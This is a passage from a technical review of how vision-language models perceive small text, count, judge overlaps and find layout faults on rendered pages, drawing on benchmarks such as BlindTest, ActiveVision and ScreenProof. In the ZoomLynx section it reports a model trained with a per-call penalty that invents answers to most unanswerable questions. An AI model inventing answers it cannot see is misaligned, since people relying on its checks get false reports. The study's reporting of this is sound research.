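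Ge and colleagues recommend trying enlargement before fetching new pixels. In their simulation, a policy that fetched new pixels only when the model's confidence in its answer was below 90% fetched them for 36 to 68% of the failures and kept 81 to 98% of the repairs. This order makes sense when new pixels are hard to get. But an agent checking its own page can usually capture it again easily, and a new capture of small text is sharper than an enlargement and more likely to help.

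An agent that wrote the page also has an advantage in finding the region, because it can take the coordinates of each label from the page's code. When the models in the study had to draw the box themselves on the most heavily shrunken images, they covered the centre of the target in only 19 to 62% of questions. The agent could crop each small label in turn, with a margin in case the text has moved or spilled over.

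### How a zoom can hurt

A second look can also make a correct answer wrong. In tests by Ge and colleagues, zooming into the correct region had this effect on 2 to 6% of questions. The harm matters most when the text was already readable. On TextVQA at full resolution, zooming made 30 of 1,000 answers wrong for Qwen2.5-VL and 39 for Qwen3-VL, and Qwen3-VL's overall accuracy didn't improve.

Too much enlargement can also make results worse. When text was enlarged using only pixels the model had already received, going from 8 to 32 times per side lowered the share of repaired failures by 16 to 18 points. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), a study of how models perceive typography, found that doubling the size of document images lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 4.4 points. The model's accuracy on font size fell to chance, although it got better at recognising font families. Shrinking the images to a quarter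 of their width and height lowered accuracy by more than 12 points for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. An agent should therefore use an enlarged crop to read a footnote, but use the page at its normal size to judge whether the footnote is too small.

Cropping also removes context. A tight crop of a label may show perfect text but leave out the bar it should label. Anthropic warns against cutting away important context just to enlarge text. Sending the whole page with the crop avoids this problem, and the zooms in both *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* and *Know When to Zoom* worked this way.

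### Models trained to zoom

A fixed rule for zooming wastes calls on details that are already clear, so some researchers train models to decide when to zoom. In *ZoomLynx*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to choose when to zoom, where to zoom and when to stop, with up to three zoom calls per question. They ran the model on new questions, kept its failed crops and had a larger model continue from each failure to a better crop. The training data therefore included recoveries from the small model's own mistakes.

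They tested the result on Aperture-580, their own set of 580 questions, including some that don't require zooming and some that can't be answered even with it. The last column shows a version trained further with reinforcement learning that penalized each call.

| Behaviour on Aperture-580 | Before training | After training on examples | After adding a cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoomed when it was unnecessary | 75.3% | 28.4% | 20.4% |
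| Zoomed when it was necessary | 83.2% | 87.1% | 83.1% |
| First crop contained all the evidence | 47.4% | 70.7% | 66.7% |
| Found the place and answered correctly after a bad first crop | 40.7% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| Declined to answer an unanswerable question | 70.3% | 79.7% | 59.5% |

Training on examples improved every measure. The version penalized for each call zoomed less but invented answers to 40.5% of the unanswerable questions. Wei and colleagues point out that its training data had no such questions, so the penalty may not have caused this. Inventing answers is a serious failure in a visual self-check, because an agent that can't read a label should report that instead of passing the page.

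A version trained on pairs of better and worse responses scored 94.8% on V\*, compared with 87.4% for GPT-5.5 and 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On ZoomBench it scored 62.6%, against about 61% for both larger models. But the larger models had no zoom tool, and they did better on several other benchmarks, including one with 8K images. Some of the gain may come from the training rather than the zoom, since another 4-billion-parameter model reached 92.7% on V\* in a single pass.

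ZoomLynx's tool also sharpens small crops with super-resolution, a method that fills in plausible detail. This can make a character look legible when the original pixels don't support it, so the researchers instruct the model to check details against the plain crop. Replacing super-resolution with ordinary enlargement made no clear difference to accuracy. A page checker can render real detail instead, so it has little reason to risk using super-resolution.

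### From small open models to frontier models

The exact percentages Ge and colleagues report probably don't apply to frontier models. The images they shrank most are closer to GPT-6 Astra's "low" setting or a sheet of thumbnails than to an ordinary screenshot. Even the older Claude limits leave the example page with about a third of its pixels, so the results at 4 times downsampling are a better guide for most agents.

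The main finding seems to carry over, at least to mid-sized commercial models. Vohra and Xu asked 601 questions about small details in large photos, first with the whole photo and then with an overview plus up to nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. The tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models. On the 304 photos that Claude received at full size, the tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku 5.5 and 5.3 for Sonnet 5.5. Those photos had no lost pixels for the tiles to restore, so the gains could instead come from more tokens per object or from an easier search, because each tile contains less to look through.

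A two-step zoom, in which the model first names a region and then receives a crop of it, worked about as well as tiles while using about 40% as many image tokens. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the zoom scored 83.0% and tiles scored 80.5%. With Sonnet 5.5, the zoom scored 81.0% and tiles scored 83.5%. The current commercial models could therefore find the region far more often than the small open models, although the commercial models had much sharper images.

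Vohra and Xu also tried to predict from size alone which photos needed a zoom, assuming a detail 16 pixels high. Under this rule, Claude and Gemini received almost every photo without a zoom and missed nearly all of the gain from zooming. On V\*, tiles helped even though the typical target was 36 pixels across. The 5- or 6-pixel threshold for reading clean text therefore doesn't predict whether a model will notice that a small icon is wrong or that a line touches a label.

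Claude's reported uncertainty is a better signal than Gemini's that a question needs tiles. When shown the whole photo, both models said they couldn't tell on about half of the questions that they answered correctly only with tiles. Claude usually reported low confidence on the rest, and it gave a confident wrong answer on 5 to 9% of all these questions, compared with 43 to 48% for Gemini. Using tiles only after an unsure reply brought Claude within 1.4 points of its score with tiles on every question, with 62 to 70% of the image tokens.

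On the printed codes, by contrast, no model tended to claim to have read text far below its readable size. Vohra and Xu suggest that the format explains the difference, because a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess and a random code doesn't. Asking a model whether a slide has any faults also offers an easy guess, that it has none. Asking it instead to copy out the source note and mark any character it can't read should make lost detail easier to notice.

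## Counting, overlap and boundaries in simple images

A model can receive a chart at full size and still miscount the bars or miss that a line touches a label. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (*Vision language models are blind*, 2024) built BlindTest to study such judgments separately, using plain drawings of lines, circles, squares and words. Each drawing comes with one direct question, so the model doesn't have to work out what to look for.

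### BlindTest and its successors

BlindTest has seven tasks, one of which uses both circles and pentagons. The researchers ran them on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Task | Mean of four models | Best model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often two lines cross (0, 1 or 2) | 56.8% | 75.4% | 33.3% |
| Decide whether two circles overlap or touch | 86.7% | 93.6% | 50.0% |
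| Name the circled letter in a word | 79.4% | 87.9% | 5.8% |
| Count overlapping circles | 39.4% | 66.5% | 20.0% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 31.0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| Count nested squares | 75.0% | 92.1% | 25.0% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 47.4% | 74.3% | 4.6% |
| Count the single-coloured paths between two stations | 48.9% | 58.2% | 33.3% |

The overall mean was 58%, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 78%. The researchers expected people to score 100%.

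In two small open models, the vision encoder captured the information needed for the two-circle and line-crossing tasks, but the language model failed to use it. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output, and it solved both tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy.

All of these models are now old. ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) lists BlindTest among the tests where the company's model has industry-leading scores. A leading score can still be well below 100%, so current models may not have solved the test. Newer benchmarks show more clearly how current models perform.

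### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with images. The models had no tools, so they couldn't zoom in or write code. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

The usual score, pass@1, is the share of attempts that are correct, so a model that gets c of its six attempts at a question right scores c/6. A stricter score, pass^4, is the probability that four attempts drawn at random from the six are all correct. It equals C(c,4) / C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from n. The family pass^4 is the product of the pass^4 scores for the four questions in a family, or the probability that all 16 drawn attempts, four per question,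 are correct.

Suppose a model has to count the mugs in four similar pictures. It is right on all six attempts for three of the pictures and on five of six for the last. Its pass@1 is 23/24, or 96%. For the last picture, pass^4 is 5/15, so the family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%. If the model were right on only three of six attempts for the last picture, the family pass^4 would be zero, although pass@1 would be 87.5%.

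The top five models had a pass@1 of 96 to 98%. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are clearly not spread at random. If each attempt independently had a 97.8% chance of success, it would get all 16 attempts right only 70% of the time, not 92.4%. It tends to fail the same few questions every time, so asking it again would rarely correct a mistake. Claude Haiku 5.5 is more erratic, so asking it again would be more useful. On an average question, it had an 89% chance of being right at least once in four attempts and a 76% chance of being right all four times.

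A model judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to mistakes in visual perception, including 31% to a misjudged position, direction or path and 23% to miscounting. These shares are approximate, but a second judge from another company named the same cause in 84% of cases. Of 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses, typically off by one. Such an error might not matter in a photo caption, but an agent checking that a chart has all its labels needs the exact number.

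Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Across all 18 models, the average gain on object counting was 1.9 points, the smallest of the 20 subcategories. Earlier models showed a similar result on BlindTest, where Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.8% and its "thinking" version 71.6%.

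The scores don't measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues picked questions that models got wrong. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. But 16 of the 18 models they tested were released after the collection ended, so the questions weren't chosen because those 16 failed them.

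On the original questions that made it into the final set, individual human raters were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' pass@1. The subcategories that people found easier tended to be harder for models. Object counting, for example, was among the easiest for people and among the hardest for models.

### Two harder tests

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on a similar test. Su, Lin and colleagues collected short-answer questions about images and kept only those that three annotators all answered correctly. They then removed questions that models already solved reliably, which left 2,876. A model passes a question if any of its three attempts is correct, which is far more lenient than pass^4, where all four attempts must be correct. A model with a 50% chance of being right on each attempt would pass 87.5% of questions under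 the first rule and 6.25% under pass^4.

Even so, the best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, scored only 65.6%. That is a large improvement on the 37.2% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the gains were uneven.

| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| Tracing a line | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognising a contour | 24.6% | 68.9% |
| Judging relative orientation | 23.1% | 56.5% |
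| Recognising details in a grid | 54.3% | 92.6% |
| Reading a chart | 55.8% | 78.7% |

No model scored above 27.5% on counting. The line-tracing result is less certain than it looks, because all eight models' scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests the group has only 25 questions. The comparison with people is also somewhat unequal, since the annotators could zoom in on the original images. Su and colleagues caution that a wrong answer may come from misreading the question or faulty reasoning as well as from poor perception.

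*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) goes further with ActiveVision, a benchmark of 17 tasks that no one can solve at a glance. Each task has five images. A program first draws the exact geometry, such as a tangle of closed loops, and an image model then redraws it as a realistic photo, in which the loops become ropes on driftwood. The shapes and positions are random, which makes them hard to summarise in words, so a model that describes the image once and then reasons from the description will have lost the details it needs.

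The best model, GPT-5.5, answered 9 of the 85 questions correctly (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 answered 3 (3.5%). Three people averaged 96.1% and took about 34 seconds per image. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased its cost nearly a hundredfold and its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%. GPT-5.5 also scored 2.4%, or two correct answers, when it received no image.

These results are from July 2026, before GPT-6, and may be out of date. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-5.5 had a family pass^4 of 51.7%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This improvement and the jump in line tracing on *HumanSightBench* are reasons to expect newer models to do better on ActiveVision too. The older runs are still useful because they show in detail how models fail.

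### What makes counting fail

The number of objects affects counting accuracy most. In BlindTest, all four models counted five overlapping circles with at least 83% accuracy. With six circles, accuracy fell to 38% for GPT-4o, 26% for Claude 3 Sonnet and zero for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70% with six circles and 51% with nine. The effect is more gradual in the newer models. Zhang and colleagues found that every model undercounted on eight ActiveVision tasks, and missed a larger share of the objects as the true number grew. They compare this to glimpsing an image without scanning all of it.

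When there are very many objects to count, models can give answers that bear little relation to the image. One *HumanSightBench* question asks how many rings have exactly the same colour as a marked one, and the correct answer is 106. In three attempts, GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. Seed-Evolving, a ByteDance model, answered 171 once and 150 twice, and Kimi K2.6, an open model, never answered above 20. The models' written reasoning went through the image region by region and listed coordinates, but their totals varied between attempts, so an itemised count doesn't prove that the model found the items. Disagreement between attempts is a better warning sign, and an agent can check for it by asking the same question several times.

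Crowding makes shapes harder to count even when their number stays the same. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues redrew the overlapping circles increasingly far apart. Accuracy rose from 66% to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 30% to 96% for Claude 3 Sonnet, so evidently these models could count that high and most of their errors came from failing to tell the shapes apart. GPT-4o improved only from 41% to 66% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 20% to 51%, so crowding was not their only problem.

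Occlusion, where one object partly hides another, is the extreme case of crowding. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 16% of the failures involved an object that was hidden, overlapped or drawn over, such as one key in a bunch. CAPTURE, a 2025 benchmark, tests a harder skill, inferring how many objects a regular pattern contains when a box covers part of it. That skill is of little use in a visual self-check and could even do harm. If a legend covers two points of a chart, the agent should report that they are hidden, not count them as present because they would fit the pattern.

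*Getting to the Point* (2026) reports that pointing improves counting, so an agent may get a better count by asking the model to mark what it counts. The marks also give someone a list of locations to check against the image, rather than just a number.

### When expectations override the image

Models also miscount because they answer with a familiar number. In BlindTest, when Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted images with more than five overlapping circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time, apparently because the drawings resemble the Olympic logo. Even a plain drawing can therefore trigger a familiar answer, although *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026), which reuses the test, presents its simple vector graphics as a way to stop models from relying on language and context.

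*Vision Language Models are Biased*, an ICLR 2026 paper, tests models by altering familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and asking the models to count. ByteDance Seed's product page for *Seed2.0* gives scores on this test for several models from the first half of 2026: 42.8% for GPT-5.4, 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.6% for its own Seed2.0 Lite. ByteDance has an interest in these results, but an independent benchmark also ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro above GPT-5.4.

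That benchmark, *CDH-Bench* (2026), has questions about images that agree with common sense and images that contradict it. It covers counts, attributes and relations, each in a yes-or-no and a multiple-choice version.

| Model and question format | Image agrees with common sense | Image contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, yes or no | 87.7% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, multiple choice | 89.0% | 81.7% |
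| GPT-5.4, yes or no | 93.3% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.4, multiple choice | 94.7% | 58.9% |

GPT-5.4 did better than the other model on ordinary images but much worse on odd ones. In about 73% of its multiple-choice errors on the odd images, it chose the common-sense answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no such bias in counting, scoring 80% on ordinary images and 79% on odd ones in the multiple-choice version. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 94% to 69% on the same questions. The bias therefore varies widely between models, even those from the same company.

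A test with only ordinary images would have ranked these models in the wrong order for visual self-checking, which requires noticing where a page differs from how it should look. The same problem occurs with text, where a model that corrects spelling as it reads will miss a typo. In *HumanSightBench*, a comic-style bubble contains the nonsense word "cirto", and all four models whose answers the study prints read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt.

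### Why counting scores range from 27% to 90%

Current models score roughly 90% on a counting benchmark run by Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools. This does not necessarily contradict GPT-6 Astra's 27.5% in *HumanSightBench*.

Much of the gap can come from the choice of questions. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 ordinary counting questions correctly. A benchmark builder then removes 850 questions that current models, including this one, already solve. The model's score falls from 90% to 33% (50 of the remaining 150), although its ability hasn't changed. *HumanSightBench* removed questions in this way. *Humanity's First Exam* also selected questions that models failed, but it chose them using models from the spring and early summer of 2026, and later models answer many of the questions correctly.

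The images differ too. One question in *Humanity's First Exam* involves counting the mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them, and the answer is four. The answer to the ring question is 106. Accuracy drops as the number grows, so two counting tests can differ greatly in difficulty. ActiveVision also uses irregular shapes and realistic textures, and gives no credit for answers that are off by one.

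The number and spacing of the objects on the page are a better guide than any single score to whether an agent can check its count. The revenue slide has four clearly separated bars, which a current model will probably count correctly. A scatter plot with 60 points, some overlapping, is more like the rings. If one point is missing and the model's count is off by five, the check can't reveal the missing point.

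### Gaps and overlaps

BlindTest's two-circle task shows how judging whether two shapes touch depends on the distance between them. The researchers drew two filled circles of the same size and varied the gap from −25% of the diameter (a clear overlap) to 50%. The models had to say whether the circles overlapped or, in another version, whether they touched.

| Gap, as a share of the diameter | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
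|---|---|---|---|---|
| −25% (clear overlap) | 98% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| −5% (slight overlap) | 97% | 92% | 95% | 64% |
| 5% (small gap) | 18% | 70% | 32% | 82% |
| 10% | 34% | 89% | 53% | 95% |
| 25% | 67% | 98% | 93% | 100% |
| 50% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o mostly reported an overlap whenever two circles were close, even if there was a small gap between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards reporting no overlap. If overlap is the fault to be found, GPT-4o had a recall of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 82% near the point of contact, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a recall of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 18%.

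GPT-4o's pass verdicts were rare, but they were stronger evidence that two shapes did not overlap. A pass from GPT-4o multiplied the odds of an overlap by 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, compared with 0.36 / 0.82, or 0.44, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But an agent that used GPT-4o as its checker would have spent most of its time moving shapes that were already fine. To find out whether a current model is biased toward answering yes or no, a tester needs both overlapping and non-overlapping pairs, because a model that always answers yes would score perfectly on overlapping pairs alone.

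The models did about equally well at all three image sizes, even though a 5% gap measured 8 to 14 pixels in the largest drawings, which were 1,155 pixels wide, and about 3 to 5 pixels in the smallest. The gap's size relative to the shapes seems to have mattered more than its size in pixels. Since the question was direct and the background empty, these results are consistent with a perceptual limit, at least for the models of that time.

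The distance between lines also affected how accurately two models counted their crossings. When two lines ran close together, Gemini 1.5 Pro counted correctly 38% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet 19%. Both reached 100% for the lines that were farthest apart. GPT-4o stayed between 29% and 52% at every distance, so something other than closeness limited its accuracy.

The models had trouble identifying what a shape enclosed when other objects were close by. All four could read a word with a red oval drawn on it, but when asked which letter the oval surrounded, they often named the wrong one, usually a letter next to it. Adding one space between the letters raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 88% to 96%. The same kind of error could lead a model to match a highlight box to the wrong table cell or a callout to the wrong chart bar.

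### Following a line and visiting regions in turn

A person can tell whether two circles touch by looking at one place in an image, but other questions require looking at several places in sequence. To tell which label a curved leader line connects to, a person follows the line through every crossing. To count the separate regions of a map, a person looks at each one and remembers which they have already counted.

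BlindTest included a simple map task, in which coloured paths wind between four stations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted the paths between two stations correctly 93% of the time on the simplest maps, 58% on the next and 23% on the most complex. It did better when the paths were straighter and had fewer crossings.

ActiveVision requires the model to report the route itself, for example by listing the labelled points along a rope in order. Zhang and colleagues pooled 18 runs and checked how many steps of each route were correct before the first error. Most answers went wrong in the first two steps, and none gave a complete route. The models seem to have guessed the route from the overall look of the image, because if they had followed the line and slowly drifted off it, the early steps would have been right.

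GPT-6 Astra's 84% on line tracing in *HumanSightBench* suggests considerable progress, but it doesn't measure the same thing as the ActiveVision result. *HumanSightBench* requires a short answer and accepts one success in three attempts, while an ActiveVision answer has to list every step in order. A model could identify where a line ends without being able to identify what it crosses. An agent checking a flowchart needs to do both, since an arrow may end at the right box after running through another one.

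Models also struggle to compare two images, as an agent does when it checks its render against a design. In two ActiveVision tasks, the model must list the cells or segments that differ between two panels. Across all runs, models missed 73 to 100% of the real differences and raised false alarms on 0 to 21% of identical panels. At medium reasoning effort and above, GPT-5.5 missed every difference and raised no false alarms, because it answered "none" nearly every time. A low false-alarm rate can therefore come from a model that answers "none" whether or not the images differ, in which case its answer is not evidence that they match.

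Code helps with some of these tasks. Three coding agents received the images and could write their own analysis programs. The agent with Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the questions, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 37.6%, and the agent with Claude Opus 4.8 solved 24.7%. All three did best at comparing shapes, which a program can do by cropping and measuring. Following routes remained hard. Codex solved 1 of the 25 route questions, and the Fable 5 agent solved 10.

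The agents often failed to notice their programs' errors. In a hedge maze, one program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drew a path through it. The agent accepted the path even though it could view the drawing. A program that extracts shapes from pixels therefore still needs a checker that can see the image accurately. An agent can often avoid this problem on its own page by using a geometry check.

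### How far simple shapes carry over to pages

Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, disliked the title and framing of the BlindTest paper, which compared models to short-sighted or blind people on the basis of a handful of geometric puzzles. A further objection is that agents are rarely asked to count interlocking pentagons, and real pages have words, colours and regular layouts that may make the same judgments easier.

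In BlindTest, the four models correctly counted the rows and columns of an empty grid only 34% of the time on average. With a word in each cell, accuracy nearly doubled, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 60% to 89%. Tables on real pages contain text, so the empty grids probably understate how well the models would do in use. ActiveVision's tangled ropes are likewise far more complicated than most charts, so its 10.6% result doesn't indicate the error rate on slides.

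These weaknesses persist in richer images. *Humanity's First Exam* and *HumanSightBench* use photos, screenshots, charts and diagrams, and counting and spatial judgments still cause a large share of the errors. Familiar content helps a model when the page looks as expected, but finding faults depends on noticing when it doesn't, and then familiarity misleads the model, as the altered logos and the misread "cirto" show.

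Simple drawings are also easier to check than a full page because the model is told what to judge, has nothing else to look at and doesn't have to decide whether shapes are meant to touch. On the revenue slide, the dashed line is supposed to cross the chart and is a fault only where it runs through a number. Someone has to suspect that number before they can ask about it directly. Failures on simple drawings are therefore more informative than successes. A model that can't tell a small gap from an overlap between two circles will probably struggle with a bar that ends just short of the target line, but it may still overlook the bar even if it passes the circle test.

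## Finding truncated, overlapping and badly spaced text on a page

The questions in BlindTest name the shapes the model has to judge, but a model checking a finished page has to find one bad label among dozens of good ones without being told that anything is wrong. *ScreenProof*, the November 2026 benchmark of phone screens with planted faults, tests this harder task. Sun and colleagues give the model a screenshot, with no design to compare it with, and ask it to decide whether the page is clean or faulty. For each fault, the model has to draw a box, name the element and the kind of fault, and give a short reason.

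### How the benchmark plants and scores faults

Most of the screens are web pages in the styles of eight phone systems. A program changes one thing in a page's code, for example so that a title runs off the screen. It then renders the page again and reads the changed element's position from the browser, so the researchers know where each fault is without drawing boxes by hand. They discard copies in which the change isn't visible.

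The main test has 2,765 screenshots. Of these, 607 are clean (120 real screenshots and 487 generated pages), and each of the others has one fault. Of the faults, 920 would be wrong in any design, such as overlapping elements, a missing image or text too faint to read. The other 1,238 are elements that don't match the rest of their page, such as a single button with sharp corners. Only 47 of the faults are text overflow and 115 are overlap, so the overall scores are weak evidence about either.

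A separate test of text layout includes 367 faults in letter spacing, line height and line breaks, along with 75 clean pages and 71 "hard negatives", where all similar elements have the same unusual spacing. Because the spacing on these pages is consistent, the model should report nothing.

A finding counts only if the model's box and the true box have an intersection over union (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) of at least 0.5. Suppose a label is 200 pixels wide and 20 high. A box of the right width that starts 10 pixels too high and ends 10 pixels too low covers 8,000 square pixels, while the label covers 4,000, so it scores exactly 0.5 and just passes. A model can therefore notice a fault in a single line of text and still be marked as missing it because its box is slightly loose. But this accounts for few of the misses. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raised the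 share of text-layout faults found only from 47% to 51% for Gemini 4 Argon and from 54% to 56% for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol.

### Missed faults and flagged clean pages

The table gives the main test results for five frontier models and for ProofJudge, a small model the researchers trained for this task.

| Judge | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated pages flagged | General faults found | Style faults found | Precision | F1 |
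|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 35% | 0.37 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 25% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% | 22% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 66% | 40% | 26% | 22% | 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 45% | 31% | 17% | 20% | 0.22 |
| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% | 62% | 0.48 |

The frontier models flagged 18–62% of clean real screens and 18–82% of clean generated pages, and each found fewer than half of the faults. Argon raised the fewest false alarms, but about two thirds of its boxes were wrong. That share would probably be higher in everyday use, because 78% of the pages in this test have a fault, and a set with more clean pages gives a judge more chances to raise false alarms.

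More reasoning didn't help gpt-6.1-sol. Sun and colleagues ran it at five levels of effort on a subset of 138 pages, and its F1 stayed between 0.19 and 0.24 while the time per page rose from 14 seconds to 70. Argon's F1 was 0.33 on one run and 0.25 on a second run at the same setting, so a test of this size can't reliably rank two similar judges.

### Which text faults models find

In the text-layout test, recall depended heavily on the kind of fault.

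| Fault | Number | Gemini 4 Argon | gpt-6.1-sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | ProofJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word broken in the middle | 50 | 86% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Needless ellipsis | 72 | 81% | 81% | 82% | 96% |
| Lines touch | 20 | 60% | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| Letters further apart than in similar labels | 46 | 41% | 59% | 80% | 46% |
| Short label wraps onto a second line | 23 | 43% | 26% | 43% | 26% |
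| One word or character alone on the last line | 73 | 22% | 25% | 55% | 14% |
| Lines further apart than in similar paragraphs | 17 | 18% | 35% | 35% | 0% |
| Characters touch | 66 | 17% | 27% | 73% | 5% |
| **All faults** | 367 | 47% | 54% | 72% | 43% |
| *Clean pages flagged* | 75 | 32% | 49% | 80% | 15% |
| *Hard negatives flagged* | 71 | 56% | 68% | 96% | 13% |

The models did best on faults that change how the text reads, such as a broken word or an ellipsis. They did worse when every letter was correct and only the spacing was wrong. To make characters touch, the program moves them closer together by 0.08 or 0.12 em. One em is the font size, so in 20-pixel text these shifts are 1.6 and 2.4 pixels. At 0.08 em, Argon found 3% of these faults and gpt-6.1-sol found 9%. When the program moved letters apart by 0.06 em, or 1.2 pixels in the same text, Argon found none of the faults and gpt-6.1-sol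 found 8%.

A model can therefore read a label correctly and still miss that its letters are jammed together. These misses are unlikely to come from images being shrunk, because the screens measure 720 by 1,600 pixels, which is within Claude's current limits and Gemini's default. The judges received only whole screens, so we can't tell from the results whether an enlarged crop would have helped.

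When a model doesn't report a single word left alone on the last line, it may have detected the word but not classed it as a fault, since web pages often break lines this way. If an agent's house style forbids such endings, the prompt for the check should mention them explicitly.

### Why Claude Opus 5.5 finds more

Opus found 73% of the labels with touching characters, far more than the other models. Sharper perception may explain some of this, but Opus also flagged 80% of the clean pages, and a model that reports more faults will hit more of the real ones, some of them by chance. Qwen3.5-9B, the untrained base model of ProofJudge, is an extreme case. It draws about eight boxes per page, and it hit 44% of a group of planted icon faults that look normal on their pages, while Argon and gpt-6.1-sol found none of them.

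Argon, gpt-6.1-sol and Opus flagged more of the hard negatives, where the spacing is unusual but the same everywhere, than of the ordinary clean pages. The rate rose from 32% to 56% for Argon, from 49% to 68% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 80% to 96% for Opus. These models evidently react to unusual spacing even when it is consistent, although the fault they are looking for is a difference between one label and its neighbours. ProofJudge, which had many consistent pages in its training data, showed no such increase.

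Opus flags so many clean pages that its flags are only weak evidence of a fault. Even if it flagged every faulty page, a flag would multiply the odds of a fault by only 1/0.80, or 1.25. The corresponding maximum is 3.1 for Argon and 6.7 for ProofJudge. An agent could still use Opus to propose places to inspect if a second check on each place is good at rejecting false alarms.

### Wrong labels and invisible faults

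Some pages that the judges seemed to flag wrongly did have faults. One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found 85 with a wrong label. Either a page labeled "clean" had a fault, or a planted change was hidden or looked fine. Leaving these items out changed no judge's F1 by more than 0.01. This is only partly reassuring, because the 85 items are a small share of the test and, if the checked items are typical, several hundred wrong labels remain among the others.

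In a second check, three AI judges, working separately and without labels, looked for anything wrong on 75 supposedly clean generated pages. On 13 pages, two judges drew a box around the same place, such as a send button cut off at the edge of the screen. Excluding those pages lowered Argon's false-alarm rate on this set from 20% to 16% and gpt-6.1-sol's from 41% to 39%. Most of the alarms were therefore the models' mistakes, which agrees with the first check.

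The icon results are harder to interpret. Frontier models found only 5–19% of the 188 icons that the program had taken from another phone system. Three AI judges examined 62 of these icons and decided by majority vote that 43 look normal on their page. One example is a back arrow where the system would use a chevron. These 43 icons break only one brand's conventions, which the screenshot doesn't show. Argon found none of them, and Opus found 3. Of the 19 that do look out of place, Argon found 5, gpt-6.1-sol 4 and Opus 6. Even the visible icon faults are hard to find, but the low overall figure mostly reflects faults that no one could identify from the page alone.

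### Naming a fault inside a marked box

When a red box marked the defect, the frontier models named 41 to 59 of the 70 defects, compared with about 12 for random guessing. Argon did best, naming 59 (84%), which is more than double the 38% of general faults it found on unmarked pages.

The box gives the model a hint, and the answer options also tell it which faults to consider. The two tests also used different screenshots, so the size of the gap is approximate. To isolate the effect of search, a tester would have to mark some regions with faults and some without, and ask the same question about each.

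Lack of design knowledge probably doesn't explain why frontier models often miss defects such as a label running off the screen. When asked general design questions in text alone, they correctly answered every one for which they gave a readable answer (28 to 31 questions).

### What training changes

ProofJudge began as Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 11,424 images, 42% of them clean pages, and left its vision encoder unchanged. Its F1 in the main test rose from 0.04 to 0.48. The encoder must therefore have already captured much of the necessary detail, as the encoders did in the small models that failed BlindTest. Some of the gain is unrelated to vision, since the model also learned the answer format and stopped drawing eight boxes on every page.

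A confidence threshold prevents most of ProofJudge's false alarms. ProofJudge keeps a finding only if it estimates the probability that the page is clean at below about 1.1%. With this threshold, it flags 2% of clean real screens and 9% of clean generated pages. Without it, those rates rise to 25% and 58%, but F1 drops only to 0.46, so the two versions look almost the same when compared by F1 alone.

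ProofJudge has an advantage over the other judges because the same program planted the faults in its training pages and in the test pages, though the pages were different. Gaps in its training also limit what it detects. It found 96% of the needless ellipses but only 5% of the touching characters.

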